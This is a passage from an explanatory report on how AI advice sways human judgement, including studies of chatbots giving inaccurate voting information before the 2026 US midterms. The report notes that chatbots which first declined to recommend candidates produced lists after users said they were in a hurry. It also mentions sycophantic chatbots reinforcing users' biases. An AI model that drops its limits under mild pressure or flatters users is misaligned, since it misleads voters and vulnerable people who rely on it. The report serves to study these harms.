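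People changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. Part of this difference came from people's beliefs about AI. When Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, people changed their answer 32% of the time.

In a separate experiment, people estimated what share of a group of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share by about 25 percentage points raised people's average bias by much less, from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm improved people's judgement to a similar degree. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal, so people may be less likely to notice an algorithm's influence when it harms them.

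These results are a good reason to distrust single-session experiments, but they apply to some high-stakes decisions more than others. Most people buy a house or choose a cancer treatment only a few times in their lives, so they have little chance to learn a bias through repetition. A radiologist or a loan officer may see an AI's recommendation dozens of times a day. People can also learn good habits through repetition, as seemed to happen at Penda's clinics, where red warnings became less frequent.

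None of these experiments used a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues argue that long conversations with chatbots can create a similar loop, in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce each other and strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable people. They propose this mechanism but do not measure it. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot did not end up with reliably higher opinions of themselves than people who used a neutral one.

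### Wrong answers about voting

Voting has small personal stakes and large collective ones. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who misses a registration deadline loses little personally. But if many voters miss it, a candidate who would otherwise have lost may win. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that chatbots are prone to mistakes about voting because deadlines, postal voting rules and polling places differ between states and localities and change from one election to the next.

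The day before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NPR reported that chatbots were giving people wrong information about voting (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The report's main figures came from a study described in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Researchers asked seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI summaries, popular search questions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

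Claude gave inaccurate or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that commissioned the study said its own comparison with the website gave similar results. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) had reported in September on another study, which found that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. "Incomplete" is a broader category than "inaccurate", which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

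These studies measure e, how often the answer is wrong, but not how many people believed the answers or failed to vote as a result. Suppose a million people each ask one question about how to vote. At a rate of 5.9%, 59,000 of them would get a misleading answer. If one in 20 of those people (an invented figure) lost their vote, that would be about 3,000 lost votes.

Whether this changes a result depends on how the errors are distributed. Imagine 1,000 voters in one district, each with a 5.9% chance of getting a misleading answer. If the errors are independent, about 59 voters get one, and the number will almost always be between 35 and 85. If all 1,000 ask the same chatbot and get the same answer, there is a 5.9% chance that everybody gets a misleading answer; otherwise nobody does. The average is 59 either way. For headlamp purchases, only the average matters, because the total loss is the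 sum of each buyer's loss. In a district decided by 300 votes, only the shared error could change the winner, and only if it took many more votes from one candidate than from the other.

Some groups of voters may also receive more errors than others. Gardner reports that the services failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is less dangerous than a wrong date, since the voter may then check an official website, but it still leaves Spanish speakers with less help.

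Voting also shows why personal stakes and gravity must be kept separate. Holstein's formula for when to accept an AI's answer depends on what the person could gain or lose. A voter with almost nothing to lose personally has little reason to spend ten minutes checking a deadline, however much the election matters to the country. People may therefore be least careful when their mistakes add up to a large loss for everyone.

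Chatbots can also help voters. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues with nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35, in which a chatbot built to give voting advice greatly increased people's knowledge. A general chatbot that gives most people correct deadlines may help some of them vote when they would otherwise have missed the date.

### Reasons the experiments may overstate the harm

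The San Diego experiment used summaries chosen for extreme changes in tone, so its 32-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary summaries. NPR's test of election advice has a similar weakness. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, and four gave lists of candidates only after further prompting, such as being told that the user was in a hurry. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September asked whom or what to vote for. Such selection strongly affects estimates of how often people are harmed, but not the finding that an extreme distortion can sway them.

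When researchers plant errors in a model's advice, the advice is wrong more often than it would be in ordinary use, and the error rate in the Pakistani trial was far higher than the rate reviewers found in Kenya. But each planted error may mislead people no more than a real one would.

In some experiments, people also had no second source. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, so they weren't supposed to check answers they doubted. But people often don't look for a second source even when they have one, which weakens this objection. The doctors in Pakistan had their usual reference works and the planted errors still misled them, and few of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey had checked the health advice they received.

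Hypothetical choices probably overstate some effects. Sycophantic advice had less effect on people who discussed a real conflict than on people who imagined one, and a chatbot that people trusted didn't measurably change their donations of real money. But real consequences don't reliably protect people. Summaries affected how many people bought $62,000 cars, and lawyers have risked their careers by relying on invented cases.

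Many of the experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on many tasks, though the voting figures from October 2026 show that they still make some. Better models could also make people less careful. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people made more errors on the later samples that the AI got wrong than on the earlier ones, perhaps because they had come to rely on it. Still, carelessness is unlikely to cancel out a large improvement. If the rate of distorted answers fell from 10% to 2%, c would have to grow fivefold to keep the expected harm the same, which is impossible if c is already above 20%.

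The best reason to expect less harm is that institutions check important decisions. A pharmacist may question a prescription, and an opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a citation. If four people each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, it would get past all of them only about 6% of the time:

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

But the checks have to be independent. The five lawyers who signed the Lexos brief seem to have relied on one another, and the errors were found by Overstock's lawyers, who had no reason to trust the brief. Someone at home who asks a chatbot whether to call an ambulance has no one whose job is to find errors in the answer, and often has nobody else to ask.
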